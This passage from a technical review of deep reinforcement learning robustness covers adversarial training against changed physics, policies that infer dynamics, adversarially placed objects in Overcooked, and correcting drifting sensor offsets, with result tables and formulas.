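Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, got a similar result with an adversary that changes only what the agent observes. The adversary searches for a false observation that makes the agent take the action with the lowest estimated value. It finds the gradient direction that makes this action more probable, tries several step lengths along it, and keeps the one that leads to the worst choice. They continued training already trained agents under this attack with normal physics, then tested them with different physical parameters. Control agents had the same total amount of training.

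The attacked agents earned more reward than ordinary ones over a wide range of conditions in all four tasks, including one in which a cart balances a pole, where the tests changed the cart's mass and the pole's length. These results, too, appear only as colour maps. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the gain was concentrated where the engine was barely strong enough. No policy could reach the top with a weaker engine, and the ordinary policy reached it easily with a stronger one.

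Neither study compared its adversary with a simpler alternative, such as random pushes or training on robots of different masses, so the benefit could come partly from practising in a wider range of situations, whether or not an adversary chose them. Pattanaik and colleagues also do not explain theoretically why attacks on observations should help with changed physics, which they leave to future work.

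### Newer results on changed physics

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, include agents trained on randomly varied physics in their comparison. They also address a weakness of Pinto's method, which is that an adversary can push so hard that the robot learns nothing. In their method, CoDRA, the adversary tries to maximise

$$\frac{\text{total cost to the controller}}{\text{total squared size of the pushes}}.$$

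Doubling every push quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. Taken literally, this objective lets the adversary make the ratio arbitrarily large by shrinking its pushes toward zero, because the controller has some cost even when nothing pushes it. In their algorithm, Lee and Lee add 1 to the estimates they divide by, which weakens the incentive to shrink pushes that are already small.

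On a double pendulum, CoDRA had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one beyond the training range. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of changed masses, even though its adversary had applied only forces. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum. Training against forces can therefore help with changed mass, but how much it helps depends on the task.

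An adversary can also set physical parameters directly. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training in which the adversary picks the worst mass for the policy from a range, in most tasks 0.001 to 2 times the normal value. The adversary then doesn't need to use forces to imitate a change in mass, but the designer has to know in advance that mass will vary.

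In other recent work, the policy infers the new physics itself. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained policies to drive about 400 cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 and tested them on the roughly 100 most unusual ones. During training, one network receives each car's true properties, such as mass and length, and summarises them. A second network learns to produce the same summary from the car's recent observations and actions. Only the second network is needed in testing. The table gives the percentage of unusual cars that completed a lap.

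| Policy's inputs in testing | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| Observation and recent history (SPARC) | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Observation and the car's true properties | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

On familiar cars, the policy given the car's true physical properties had the best average lap times on all three tracks. On unusual cars, it completed fewer laps than the policy without this information on two of the three tracks. The properties were accurate, but their values were outside the range the network had learned to use. This resembles the problem of non-robust features, where training leads a policy to rely on an input that is useful under familiar conditions, and the policy fails when that input changes. Here, though, the input is a list of physical facts about the car rather than a faint pattern in an image.

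In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in a policy that adapts to dynamics like those in training and falls back on robust behaviour when the dynamics are unfamiliar. They report strong results in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

Sensitive directions are harder to measure in policies that use recent history. Even with fixed weights, such a policy can respond differently to the same observation if the history before it differs. A principal sensitive direction computed from single observations would mix these responses.

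### Why physics and brightness can give opposite results

Adversarially trained agents coped better than standard agents with changed mass, but in Korkmaz's tests they did worse on a brighter screen. One reason is that the disturbances used in training matched the change in mass more closely than the change in brightness. A push can have nearly the same effect as extra weight, but changing each pixel by at most one brightness level can't reproduce a screen that is 20 levels brighter.

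Another reason is feedback. When a pendulum is heavier than expected, its sensors still measure the angle correctly, so the policy can respond to too much tilt by pushing harder on the next step. A brighter screen changes the policy's input in every frame, so the policy can't use later frames to correct the error unless it has learned to allow for brightness.

"Adversarial training" also covers quite different procedures. Pinto's and Pattanaik's agents acted while an adversary disturbed them, ended up in bad positions and learned from what happened next. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with a penalty never acted on the altered frames, so they got no practice in recovering from mistakes. A robot with a heavier body will make mistakes, so this practice is probably valuable. But acting under attack isn't always better, as Zhang and colleagues found that attacking half the frames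 during training worked badly in Pong.

The tasks also differ in input size. Hopper's policy takes 11 numbers as input and the Atari policies take 28,224, so an attacker has far more small changes to combine in Atari. An experiment could separate these explanations by training Atari agents with both procedures and testing each agent on a brighter screen and with a faster ball.

### Natural changes chosen by an adversary

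An attacker can also search natural changes for the most harmful ones. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions earlier attacks that alter friction or a robot's centre of gravity between episodes. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, do this with everyday objects.

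The experiments use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, put the soup in dishes and serve it. One policy controls both cooks. The attacker may make up to three changes before the game starts, such as leaving an onion or a dish on a counter. The cooks could have produced any of these arrangements themselves. A dish on a counter is a natural change if someone left it there by chance and an attack if someone computed where to put it, but the policy receives the same observation either way.

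To choose the objects, Wang and Liu record normal games and estimate how much each placement would reduce the probability of the policy's original actions:

$$\text{estimated harm} = -\sum_t \left\langle \nabla_s\, \pi(a^*_t \mid s_t),\ \Delta \right\rangle.$$

$\Delta$ is the change the new object makes to the policy's input. The estimate is large when this change is in a direction the policy is sensitive to. If placements with a high estimate do more damage than random ones, natural changes do at least some of their harm along the same gradients that attackers use.

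The table gives average scores in three of the six kitchens, first with no added objects, then with random placements, then with chosen placements. The standard agents had extra training to make the comparison fair.

| Training | Coordination Ring | Cross | Double Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 342 / 88 / 37 | 400 / 36 / 5 | 325 / 54 / 39 |
| RADIAL | 274 / 139 / 103 | 288 / 48 / 51 | 205 / 44 / 15 |
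| Varied starting kitchens | 312 / 240 / 221 | 392 / 173 / 91 | 304 / 176 / 154 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 373 / 270 / 197 | 460 / 279 / 196 | 373 / 190 / 138 |

Across all six kitchens, the standard agents lost between 74% and 96% of their score under random placements and between 88% and 99% under chosen placements. Unlike Korkmaz's hand-picked settings, the random placements show how common harmful changes are, and in Overcooked even a typical small change is very harmful.

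Wang and Liu found that placements chosen using the gradient did more damage than random ones, even when the placements were computed for one agent and used against others. This suggests that the agents share some sensitivities. The attack also excludes placements that are common in normal play, and this filter alone made random placements more harmful, so some of the attack's advantage over unfiltered random placement comes from using unfamiliar placements. But Wang and Liu report that the attack also did more damage than filtered random placements, so the gradient seems to contribute too.

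RADIAL's results modestly support the view that training against small perturbations also protects against natural change. Its agents trained only against changes of up to 1/255 in each input, and an added onion should change the input by much more. They still did clearly better than standard agents under random placements in two of the six kitchens, and chance could explain the differences in the other four. In undisturbed kitchens, they scored 20% to 45% lower than standard agents.

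Training on altered kitchens worked much better. Wang and Liu's method first teaches a trained agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original, then continues reinforcement learning on a mix of original, random and adversarial kitchens. This also improved the score in the original kitchens. Varying the starting kitchen alone gave much of the protection, so training on the right kind of change seems to matter more than the exact training method.

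### Observations that drift

In all the tests with fixed policies so far, a change stays the same once it has happened. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, study a sensor whose error changes from one episode to the next. In episode $j$, the agent sees

$$o_t = s_t + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is an unknown offset that stays constant until the episode ends. An agent in a maze, for instance, might see its position reported a few metres too far north today and too far south tomorrow. The policy learned from recorded data without offsets. In testing, the offsets follow real-world time series, so they can jump abruptly. Methods that assume slow drift, like the worst-case planner of Lecarpentier and Rachelson, would have trouble with such jumps.

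No single observation can reveal the offset, because many combinations of position and offset produce the same reading. But the offset cancels when the agent subtracts one observation from the next:

$$o_t - o_{t-1} = s_t - s_{t-1}.$$

The agent can therefore measure how it has moved even when it can't measure where it is. If it goes north for three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. Ada and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate possible positions from such sequences of movements and actions. A second model forecasts the current offset from past offsets. Their method, FORL, combines the two estimates into a corrected position for the policy. In their experiments, FORL consistently did better than the competing methods.

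Subtracting one pixel from another would protect an Atari agent from a brighter screen in the same way, but FORL does the subtraction outside the policy, whose weights stay the same. If the estimated position is right, the policy receives the kind of input it had in training, so its sensitivities don't need to change. Sun and colleagues' denoiser repaired altered Pong frames in much the same way. Both results show that a policy can keep working in a changing environment without learning new features if something else undoes the change first.

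### When the features themselves change

A policy that keeps learning can change its features instead. When DQN partly recovered from the offset view in the Gridworld, the network might have learned to detect the same things one cell away from where they used to be, or it might have started to rely on something different. The success rate would rise in either case.

Long training under changing conditions can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One sign is that many of the network's internal units output zero for every input. Such a unit passes no gradient back to the pixels, so the policy is no longer sensitive to a feature that only this unit detected. The policy may then depend on fewer features, even if it still performs its current task well. A single change followed by 150 episodes, as in the Gridworld, is probably too little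 to show this.

None of the experiments described so far tracked a policy's sensitive directions while the policy was learning in a changing environment. Korkmaz measured them only in policies with fixed weights, and Wibowo and colleagues recorded success rates but not gradients. Beylier and colleagues came closest, tracking saliency on a fixed set of frames throughout training, but they changed the game only afterwards, to test the trained agents.

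The feature correlation quotient could be adapted for this purpose. One would store a set of frames $S$ and save copies of the policy as it learns. Let $\mathcal{L}_0(S)$ be the sensitivity matrix of the policy just before the environment changes, $\lambda_1$ its largest eigenvalue, and $\mathcal{G}_t$ the principal sensitive direction of a later copy on the same frames. Then

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{\mathcal{G}_t^\top\, \mathcal{L}_0(S)\, \mathcal{G}_t}{\lambda_1}$$

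measures how much of the old sensitivity the new direction captures. Since the frames are the same, any fall in $\Lambda_t$ comes from the weights. In the Gridworld, moving $\mathcal{G}_t$ back by one cell along each axis before calculating the quotient would distinguish the two kinds of recovery. If the quotient then returned to nearly 1, DQN would have kept its old features and only moved them. The comparison would also need an agent that kept training in an unchanged grid, because a network's features can drift even when its environment doesn't.
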